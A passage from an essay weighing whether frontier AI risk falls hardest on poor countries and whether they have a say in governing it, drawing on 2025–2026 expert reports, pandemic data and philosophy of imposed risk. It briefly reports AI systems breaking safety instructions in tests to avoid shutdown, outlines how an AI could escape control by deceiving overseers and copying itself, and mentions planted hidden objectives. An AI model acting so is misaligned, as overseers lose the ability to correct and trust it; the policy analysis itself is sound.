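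UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), which announced the report *The Next Great Divergence*, warned that AI could widen gaps between countries in incomes, abilities and quality of government. UNDP also describes a "vulnerability gap", with risks falling hardest on the people least prepared for them. Its finding that women's jobs are nearly twice as likely as men's to be highly exposed to automation compares women with men rather than rich countries with poor ones, and rich countries have a larger share of jobs at risk. UNDP's evidence about preparation is stronger. About a quarter of people in Asia and the Pacific are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. Kurtenbach's *UN warns about AI becoming another 'Great Divergence'* (2025) reported that people who have fled wars or disasters may be missing from the data that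 AI systems use to allocate help.

UNDP's argument works better if we separate exposure, the chance that a harm reaches someone, from vulnerability, which is how badly it affects them. Facebook's moderators in the United States and Kenya were exposed to the same kinds of images. The Kenyans were more vulnerable because they earned less, had fewer other job options and spent years in court over whether they could sue Meta.

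## How an AI catastrophe would fall on rich and poor countries

The distinction between exposure and vulnerability also applies to disasters that have not happened yet. A person's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe is the chance that it happens, multiplied by the chance that it reaches them (exposure) and the chance that it then kills them (vulnerability). A bank clerk in Zurich is more exposed to a computer virus than a millet farmer in Niger, but the farmer may be more vulnerable if the virus stops food and fuel from reaching his district. Under Premise 2, everyone is exposed and the poor may be the most vulnerable.

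*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) groups the dangers by cause: weak actors who use AI to cause destruction, strong actors who use it to concentrate power, and AI systems that escape human control. War between states belongs on the list too, since it could kill more people than any terrorist could.

### Current expert assessments

Bengio also helped lead the two main international assessments of 2026. He chaired the more than 100 experts behind *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which came out in February. He also co-chaired the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts convened by the United Nations, which published its preliminary report in July. The two assessments are less independent of each other than the number of experts suggests, because the panel relies on the February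 report for several of its conclusions about risk.

The UN panel found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that some systems have broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Bengio told UN News (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm, on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

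The panel concluded that the global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it relies on foreign software and has little capacity to absorb or repair the damage. This is plausible, but the panel gives weak evidence for it. In one passage that makes the claim, it cites only a dataset of stereotypes about nationalities, which has no bearing on how well a country copes with an attack. Bengio and colleagues were more cautious and, according to Computer Weekly, called for more research on how the risks vary between regions, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

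The broadest recent source of probabilities is a survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe within five years, and they could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. For each risk, they gave one estimate assuming no new safeguards and another assuming the world adopts cost-effective ones.

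| Source of risk | No new safeguards | Cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Some disasters in the table overlap, so adding up their chances would count some twice. The chances are high partly because the survey defined a catastrophe as any event causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A software failure that closed American banks for a week might qualify without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.

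Experts disagree even more about extinction. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which AI specialists gave a median estimate of 3 percent for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38 percent. The organisers paid the two groups to try to persuade each other, but neither succeeded.

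### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts consider human extinction a plausible result. Others think AI will never have the abilities this would require, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

To escape human control and cause a catastrophe, an AI system would need abilities such as deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans and copying itself to new computers. It would also need a tendency to use these abilities against people's wishes, and someone would have to deploy it where it could do damage, for example with access to a power grid or permission to move money.

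In February Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work independently for long enough to cause loss of control. They found that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the end of 2026 agents often finished tasks that take a skilled programmer a day or more, so this evidence for their judgment is out of date.

Rich countries are probably more exposed in the early stages of a catastrophe, because they are connecting AI to more of their important systems. An AI agent can't sabotage a power station in Chad if the engineers there still run it by hand. But a system that escaped human control could rent or steal computing power anywhere, and if it could resist the governments of the United States and China, Chad's government could not stop it. If it killed everyone, income would make no difference, but if people regained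 control after heavy damage, rich countries would have more money, engineers and spare equipment to rebuild with.

### An AI-assisted pandemic

A terrorist who wanted to start a pandemic could use AI to make up for missing expertise. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. The terrorist would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. According to the UN panel, scientists cannot yet say with confidence how large this danger is.

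Nearly everyone would be exposed to a virus that spreads easily through the air. Rich countries might get it first, since they have more air travel and an attacker might choose a famous city. In early 2020, COVID-19 overwhelmed hospitals in northern Italy and New York before it had spread widely in most of Africa.

The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal years. The breakdown by income group follows, with approximate population shares for comparison.

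| Income group | Share of world population | Share of excess deaths |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | 15% |
| Upper-middle | 32% | 28% |
| Lower-middle | 43% | 53% |
| Low | 9% | 4% |

Lower-middle-income countries had the highest death rate, about 30 percent above that of rich countries. The poorest countries had the lowest, but few of them register most deaths, so their figure comes largely from statistical models.

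Age explains much of this. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and poor countries have few of them. *Assessing the burden of COVID-19 in developing countries* (Levin et al., 2022) found that an infected person in a developing country was about twice as likely to die as one of the same age in a rich country. Across whole populations, the difference in age roughly cancelled out the difference in health care.

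A different pathogen might not spare the young. The 1918 influenza killed many young adults, and its death rate was far higher in poor places than in rich ones. Christopher Murray and colleagues (2006) used death records from that pandemic to estimate that a similar one in 2004 would have killed 62 million people, 96 percent of them in developing countries. The projection does not account for modern medicine, which rich countries have more of.

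Unequal access to vaccines widened the gap between rich and poor countries during COVID-19. At the end of 2021, about three in four people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Rich governments had ordered doses in advance, while many poorer ones depended on COVAX, an international scheme that bought heavily from a manufacturer in India. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the country stopped most vaccine exports. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* that vaccines would have prevented more than twice as many deaths in low-income countries than they did if each of those countries had vaccinated 40 percent of its people by the end of 2021.

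Bengio and colleagues list faster vaccine design among AI's possible benefits, but faster design would not by itself have changed who received the first doses in 2021. They also list DNA suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, networks that detect outbreaks early, and stockpiles of medicine. Screening that stops an attack protects everyone, wherever the supplier is, while a stockpile in Germany mainly protects Germans.

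### Large cyberattacks

In 2026 AI models became good enough at finding software flaws that developers hesitated to release them. According to the UN panel, models found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and turned known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, into working attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

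It is unclear whether this gave defenders in poor countries access, because the panel describes the participants as a select coalition of global organisations and identifies none from a developing country. The panel raises fair access for developing economies as an open question for international policy.

A bank in Malawi could benefit without being a member of the coalition. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and anyone can install the repaired version for free. But the bank's own software may have flaws that no member has reason to look for. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone slow to install it. Pirated software often misses updates. In 2018 the Software Alliance, an industry group that campaigns against piracy, estimated that more than half of the software in the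 Middle East and Africa was unlicensed, compared with about a sixth in North America.

Defenders also have only a short head start. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, and criminals can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. A security team in Malawi could download the same models, but no earlier than the criminals could.

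Higher income helps a country recover from an attack. In April 2022 the criminal gang Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and disabled its tax and customs systems. The government declared a national emergency and recovered with help from abroad, including from the United States. If many countries were attacked at once, those that usually send help would be busy with their own emergencies. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* surveyed 409 people who work in the field, across 57 countries. In Europe and North America, 15 percent of respondents said they lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major attack on essential services, compared with 36 percent in Africa and 42 percent in Latin America.

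### War

AI could make a major war more destructive, and also more likely, for instance by speeding up military decisions until nobody has time to check for a false alarm. Neither of the 2026 assessments covers these risks. The UN General Assembly excluded military uses from the panel's mandate, and the February report discusses weapons mainly as something that criminals and terrorists might build.

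A war between the United States and China would probably begin in East Asia, and the people nearest the fighting would die first, but hunger could spread much further. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled in *Nature Food* the effects of smoke from burning cities blocking sunlight after a nuclear war. They estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia, nearly all from starvation. Some other researchers expect far less smoke to reach the upper atmosphere, and therefore much less cooling and fewer deaths.

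In the model, who starves depends on more than poverty. Cooling damages crops most in places that are already cool, so harvests in Canada, Russia and northern Europe fall further than those in much of the tropics. Australia does well because it grows far more food than its people need. The model assumes that international trade in food stops, so a rich importer such as Japan has little advantage over a poor one. If some trade continued, rich countries could outbid poor ones for the remaining food. They could also eat grain they now feed to animals.

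In a smaller war, markets would keep working and income would matter more. Nigerian households spend more than half their budgets on food, while American households spend about an eighth. If food prices doubled, American households could cut other spending, but many Nigerian households would have to eat less.

### AI-enabled seizure of power

Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials who obey. If AI could do their work, a small group might take over a country without their cooperation. Until now wealth has protected democracies. In *Modernization* (1997), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. The reason is uncertain. If it is that rich societies have many educated people whose cooperation a ruler needs, AI could remove that protection and leave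 rich democracies as vulnerable as poorer ones.

In the meantime, poorer countries look more vulnerable because their courts and legislatures are often weaker. But they would usually buy the technology from abroad, and a foreign supplier might refuse to sell it or might be able to switch it off.

A seizure of power could also cross borders. Bengio and colleagues discuss the possibility of someone tampering with an AI model during development to give it hidden objectives, which would let a small group covertly influence everyone who relied on the model. Some researchers think ordinary security measures would prevent this. If they didn't, a government that ran its tax office or army on a foreign model would be at risk and might have no way to detect the tampering. Rich countries that import their AI would have the same problem, though they could more easily afford to test it. Such a takeover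 might kill few people and still do permanent harm, so comparisons based on deaths alone would leave that harm out.

### Whether depending less on technology protects poor countries

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable industries, and farming as among the least. More than half of workers in low-income countries are in farming, compared with about 3 percent in high-income countries. A family that grows most of its own food and pays in cash could get through a month without banks or the internet more easily than a family in a London flat.

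Relying less on digital systems protects people in poor countries mainly against cyberattacks and failures of AI systems, and it protects fewer of them every year. About four in five Kenyan adults use mobile money, so an attack on the phone network could leave many of them unable to buy food. Farmers also need fertiliser, fuel and medicine from elsewhere. In 2021 the World Health Organization estimated that malaria had killed 69,000 more people in 2020 than in 2019, and it attributed about two-thirds of the increase to disruption of malaria services during the pandemic. Many of the victims lived in African countries where COVID-19 killed relatively few people.

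### When the poor are more at risk

Whether the poor face more danger overall depends on how likely extinction is compared with smaller disasters. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Suppose it also has a 5 percent chance of causing a smaller disaster that kills 1 percent of people in rich countries and 3 percent in poor ones, and that the two can't both happen. A person in a rich country then has a 1.05 percent risk of dying (1% + 5% × 1%), and a person in a poor country has a 1.15 percent risk (1% + 5% × 3%). The next table keeps the smaller disaster the same and changes the chance of extinction.

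| Chance of extinction | Risk per person, rich countries | Risk per person, poor countries | Poor risk divided by rich risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.05% | 1.15% | 1.1 |
| 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 2.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.16% | 2.7 |

If the chance of extinction is 1 percent, the difference between rich and poor is small, and "everyone is at risk" is a good description. At the lower of Amodei's figures, a 10 percent chance that AI destroys humanity, the risk would be 10.05 percent for the rich and 10.15 percent for the poor. "The poor are most at risk" is a better description if the chance of extinction is only 0.01 percent. So people who doubt that AI could cause extinction have more reason to accept the second half of premise 2 than people who fear it, although they also think the total danger is much smaller.

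The example also assumes that the smaller disaster is three times as deadly in poor countries. The death rate from COVID-19 was only slightly higher in developing countries as a whole than in rich ones, while the projection based on 1918 implies a rate about four times as high. Exposure can also change the result. If the disaster were a cyberattack with only a one in three chance of spreading to poor countries, rich and poor would face the same risk.

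The claim that the poor would suffer more is best supported by the history of pandemics, and the evidence is weaker for cyberattacks and nuclear famine. But even if everyone faced the same risk, about five in six of the people killed would live in developing countries, so a donor who wants to prevent deaths among the world's poor does not need that claim to be true.

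## Which countries have a say over frontier AI

Even if an AI catastrophe would hit rich and poor countries equally hard, people in poor countries could still object that they were not consulted. Premise 3 is that most of the people at risk have no say in the decisions that create the risk. IISD's *Secretary-General’s Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* reports that a UN press release made almost the same complaint in September 2024, warning that AI's effects "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say".

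Which countries have a say over frontier AI depends on what counts as a say. A government has a seat in a forum if it can attend and speak, a vote if it can help decide what the forum does, and influence if developers or powerful governments act differently because of what it wants. A government can have a seat without influence. In June 2026, Kenya was a guest at the summit of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, in the same week that a US order was keeping everyone in Kenya from using Anthropic's newest models.

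### The count of 118 countries

The UN formed its High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, in 2023. The group's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examines which of the 193 UN member states had joined each of seven AI initiatives that the group selected from outside the UN system.

Of seven international initiatives on AI, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all, while 118 countries had joined none. Two of the initiatives were the sets of AI principles that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the G20 adopted in 2019. The others were a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. Countries counted only if their governments had joined in their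 own right, not just through the European Union or the African Union.

| UN regional group | Countries | Joined none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

This result is partly due to the choice of initiatives. Only G7 members could join the G7 ministers' statement, so at most seven countries could have joined every initiative. The group also left out a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics by the UN agency UNESCO and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, all of which had nearly universal support. Including any one of them would have reduced the number of countries that had joined none from 118 to almost zero.

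Leaving them out made sense if the aim was to see who takes part when the leading AI powers make their own arrangements. But joining one of the seven gave a country little power. Most were statements of principle, and signing the Bletchley Declaration gave a government no control over the models it described. The count measures participation, and many more countries take part now than in 2024.

### The forums in late 2026

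| Forum | Members | Powers | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 38 OECD countries, plus others such as Brazil and Egypt | Makes recommendations | The G20 adopted principles based on them |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Seven rich democracies and the EU | Asks companies to report how they manage risks | Revised reporting framework, May 2026 |
| Council of Europe convention | Open to countries outside Europe | Will bind countries that ratify it | No ratifications by August 2026 |
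| AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | Whoever the host invites | Issue non-binding declarations | Safety promises from 16 companies at Seoul |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding; Kenya is the only African member | Compares methods of testing models | Joint tests in ten languages, 2025 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, serving as individuals | Assesses evidence | Preliminary report, July 2026 |
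| UN Global Dialogue | All 193 UN members | Discusses | First session, July 2026 |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 38 founding members | Will run joint programmes and coordinate standards | Founding agreement, July 2026 |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | The G20 | Britain has yet to publish a text | None yet |

Poor countries take part in the G7 only as guests. France included Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in the discussions at Évian in June 2026. It also invited executives from six American and European companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who discussed regulation with the leaders over a working lunch, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026). These companies thus had better access to the G7 than most governments did. The leaders' final texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, so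 it's unclear how much weight its founders give it.

The Council of Europe convention is the only agreement in the table designed as binding international law on AI itself. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped draft it. When it opened for signature, the Council's secretary general called it a treaty with "a potentially global reach" (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024). Two years later, fewer than half of the eligible countries had signed it and none had ratified it, according to Magliveras (2026).

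The AI summits have drawn in more countries over time but asked less of them. At Bletchley in 2023, 28 countries, including China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, signed a declaration about catastrophic risks. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 was the first held in a developing country. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, which concentrated on spreading AI's benefits.

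#### The two UN bodies

The scientific panel is a rare case in which a vote by developing countries changed something. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, over American opposition. They come from all five UN regions, and one of the two co-chairs is the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. But the co-chairs decided not to make policy recommendations, which they thought would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel therefore gives poor countries a share in describing the problem but leaves the decisions to others.

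More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. In its invitation, the UN promised every country a seat at the table, but more than 20 countries did not attend. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules, and its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

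In their Geneva statements, the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules to rest on human rights law, while the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. EJIL: Talk! found that universal access to AI technology was the idea most likely to produce commitments. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the session, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first. Most other groups, such as researchers and civil society, put safety first.

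So when poor countries' governments gained a say over frontier AI, they used it mainly to ask for more AI. This weakens the assumption that giving them more power would make frontier AI safer. It doesn't refute premise 3, since people can want a technology and still want a say in how its dangers are handled.

#### China's organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) will give each member one vote, so China will have the same vote as Laos or Togo. According to Magliveras, its Council will try to decide by consensus and, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. If all 38 founding members join, 26 will make a quorum, and 18 of them could pass a decision.

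China will still have much more influence than that. It proposed the organisation, hosts the headquarters in Shanghai and was the first country to ratify the agreement, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so WAICO could begin work with three members, any two of which would make a quorum. Its tasks under the agreement include matching countries that need AI with suppliers, building skills and coordinating technical standards for civilian AI. They do not include inspecting developers or stopping the release of a model, so the Council could not block a dangerous model even by unanimous vote.

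Ten of the first 29 countries to sign the agreement establishing WAICO were African, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and Togo and Sudan signed two weeks later. Some participants in a July discussion hosted by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, were therefore wrong to say that it had few African members. Their criticism that WAICO is for show is fairer. At the launch, Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Spread over about 130 countries, that is fewer than eight people per country each year.

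Giving a government a vote does not necessarily give its people a say. WAICO's signatories include Belarus, Cuba and Sudan, whose citizens cannot vote out the rulers who represent them there. Premise 3 is about people, so any count of governments will overstate how many people have a say.

#### Britain's proposal

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants it to agree on a Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI is used for science and medicine but kept from criminals. The third aim would matter most to countries that cannot test models themselves, provided the experts publish their findings.

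The G20 includes large developing countries such as Brazil, India and Indonesia, and since 2023 the African Union has had a seat on behalf of its 55 members. Bangladesh and Pakistan, which together have more than 400 million people, are not members. The host has some control over who attends. In November 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in Miami. Because the G20 works by consensus, the United States or China could block the compact.

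### What developing countries asked for in September 2026

The UN's annual meetings in New York followed several safety breaches at AI companies. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI there, compared with five delegations four years earlier (*Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, a Reuters report in Dunya News, 2026).

The Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not remain "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She objected that they had to accept standards they had little part in writing. Rahman asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears its risks and who answers for the harm. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted developing countries to have an equal voice on AI, as he did on climate change.

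The speakers Reuters quoted asked for a part in writing the rules. None asked for a vote on whether a company may train or release a particular model, although those decisions create most of the risk that premise 3 describes. Some leaders would not want to restrict developers anyway. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, told a conference in Shanghai in July that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). He wanted countries to be able to join the AI economy first.

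Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also spoke at the Security Council session. Congo has a temporary seat on the Council, so unlike the two executives it can vote on resolutions. But it cannot delay a model with a single decision, as Altman can. President Trump, whose government has a veto on the Council, dismissed fears about AI that week as a "hoax".

### What it takes to use a seat

To follow AI diplomacy in summer 2026, a government needed people at the G7 in Évian in mid-June, at an American summit on AI supply chains in Washington ten days later, in Geneva in early July and in Shanghai the week after. On 7 July, three UN events on digital technology were running in Geneva at once. The United States or Germany could send specialists to each. A small country might have one official responsible for AI, who also handles telecoms and data protection, and that work goes undone whenever the official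 travels.

Preparation also takes staff to read the panel's report, compare it with other countries' positions and clear a statement with several ministries. Governments that can't do this tend to sign joint statements, which usually include only what the whole bloc can accept. The bloc's position may not reflect what Malawi, for instance, would have wanted.

The hardest barrier is probably technical evaluation, meaning tests of what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel, said in Geneva that countries in the Global South generally lack the ability to evaluate models, audit their safety and set standards (王 and 陈, 2026, *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*). A government that cannot test a model has to rely on what the developer or another government says about it. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, saw the same weakness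 in African countries' national AI strategies, whose safety commitments they thought probably exceeded what the responsible institutions could carry out.

Rich countries have much more say over frontier AI than poor ones. The American government's testing centre has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. Britain's latest budget added £500 million for a package that includes testing frontier AI and protecting schools and hospitals from cyberattacks. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. That would be a cheap way to close part of the gap, but the countries that accepted would still depend on Britain's access to the models, which is largely voluntary on the companies' part.

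### Who decides whether a model comes out

Company leaders decide whether to train a frontier model, how much to spend on it and, in most cases, when to release it. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI finished a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and then decided not to release it because it fell short on safety. The company set the safety bar, ran the tests and made the decision itself. People in poor countries may well have been safer as a result, but they had no part in the decision, and they would have had none if OpenAI had released the model.

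In April, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to organisations that could use it to repair software. Kerry (2026) reports in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that foreign diplomats complained the scheme was at first open only to American participants. The restriction excluded banks in rich countries such as France as well as poor ones such as Malawi.

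The American government can overrule a company, and in June it did. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, and ruled out any licensing system. Ten days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei that Anthropic's new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models were under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that another company had said it got past Mythos's safeguards, and that officials had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

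The order barred every foreign national from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company then shut the models off for all customers, Americans included, to ensure compliance. CEPA, a Washington think tank, judged that the order had turned voluntary review into required oversight. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide after strengthening its safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to The American Conservative.

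The episode shows that a government can hold back a frontier model within hours if it has legal power over the developer. Only the United States and China have much of that power over the leading companies. Chinese firms must pass a security assessment and register with the state internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. Neither government needs permission from other countries to approve a model, or to withdraw one that people elsewhere rely on.

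America's allies had no more say in the June order than Kenya did. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's senior official for technology, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe. In November, Burnham telephoned Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and asked the companies to be transparent. American citizens can vote for the president whose administration issued the order, but Congress had yet to pass AI safety regulation, even though large majorities of Americans support it, according to polls that Kerry cites.

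Rich countries have some ways to influence developers. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. California requires developers to report safety incidents. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Poor countries have fewer options. Congo's minerals matter to the electronics industry, but a rebel group controls some of the mines. Kenya's market is too small for OpenAI to worry about losing access to it. India is the main exception, because developers badly want access to its market. Smaller countries would have to act together, as Abungu and colleagues recommended.

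Premise 3 is therefore true of most people everywhere, but the governments of poor countries have less to bargain with and are less able to check what developers tell them.

### Are wide forums too slow to matter?

One objection to giving every country a say is that AI changes faster than 193 governments can negotiate. The UN panel reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, agents will handle tasks about three to six times as long by the time the Global Dialogue meets again, ten months after its first session. By contrast, the American order took effect the day Lutnick sent it.

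The number of countries involved only partly explains the delay. The Council of Europe has far fewer members than the UN, and they are more alike, yet none of them ratified its AI convention in two years. Chatham House, a London think tank, blames the United States and China for the lack of enforceable agreements. The United States sees no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China won't let outsiders inspect confidential models. Neither position would change if the two countries negotiated alone.

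Countries could also govern AI through many small forums instead of one big one. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that it is too early to consolidate AI governance, because a varied set of bodies can learn and adapt faster. That may be true, but such a system favours governments with enough staff to attend every forum and take each issue to the one that suits them.

The UN's advisory body answered the objection about speed in its 2024 report, arguing that rules must be global to prevent a race to the bottom on safety and to detect incidents that cross borders. The strength of this argument depends on what a rule covers. The United States and China have received about 82 percent of new AI compute since 2022, so a deal between them could cover most frontier training today without anyone else's agreement. That will be less true if the Gulf states and others build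 the data centres they have planned. Rules against misuse already need wide support. If only a few countries failed to screen orders for dangerous DNA, a terrorist would order from them, and once a developer has released an open-weight model, people can run it in any country with the chips.

Rich countries wrote the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, and only 24 countries signed it at first. China and India stayed out, and their growing refrigerator production could have undone much of the benefit. They joined after rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay for poorer countries' switch to safer chemicals. The treaty worked, but only because the countries outside it had leverage, and most poor countries have no comparable leverage over AI developers.

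A fast, effective deal between the United States and China might be the best available protection for people in poor countries, but it would still leave more than six billion people in other countries without a say over a danger that could kill them. People who want those affected to have a say only because exclusion makes harm more likely could accept such a deal. People who think everyone affected deserves a say for its own sake could accept it only as a stopgap.

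## When imposing a risk on others is unjust

Imposing a risk on people without giving them a say is not always unjust. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking their permission, and few people think this makes driving wrong. Whether premise 4 is right about frontier AI depends on what makes ordinary risks such as traffic acceptable, which philosophers have found hard to explain.

### Why a ban on imposed risk fails

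If people had a right never to face danger from others without agreeing to it, a man would violate his neighbour's right each time he made toast, because he creates a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills her. Smith uses this case in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* to show how much such a right would forbid. Sobel, in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, gives the further examples of planes flying over houses and mildly toxic pollution. Robert Nozick raised the difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asking how small a chance of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, calls it the problem of paralysis because people who had to avoid all such risks could do almost nothing.

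A rule that forbids only risks above a threshold, such as one in 500,000, goes wrong in two cases that Smith gives. In the first, a man picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which contains a bullet, spins the cylinder, points it at someone who is asleep and pulls the trigger. With six chambers, the chance of firing the bullet is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but a bystander could rightly use force to stop him. In the second, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, the one neighbour who shares the pond has a one in a thousand chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, each of the million people downstream has a one in a million chance. A threshold between those two numbers would forbid the pond and allow the river, although the chance that somebody comes to harm is about 63 percent at the river and 0.1 percent at the pond.

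Thresholds also work badly for frontier AI because developers release one model after another. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's personal limit, which is to accept at most a 2 percent chance of human extinction for the sake of advanced AI. If each new model carried the full 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. A limit would have to cover the combined risk of all developers' models, which no single company can guarantee.

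Another solution, from the philosopher David McCarthy, is that every imposed risk infringes a right, but a good enough reason can justify the infringement. Smith objects that the reasons for making toast are trivial, and a right offers little protection if someone's wish for toast can outweigh it. It doesn't help that the man with the toaster means no harm. Suppose his toaster is broken, and a stranger offers him a slice if he will fire one of the 100,000 revolvers at the sleeper. He only wants toast, but what he does is hardly better than firing for fun. AI developers don't mean to endanger anyone either, so their defence has to rest on the benefits of imposing the risk and who receives them.

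Professional risk analysts usually add up the benefits and the expected harm and accept the risk if the benefits are larger. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90 percent chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in a thousand chance of dying. Comparing expected deaths favours sending the repairman, since releasing the gas would kill ten people on average. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to him.

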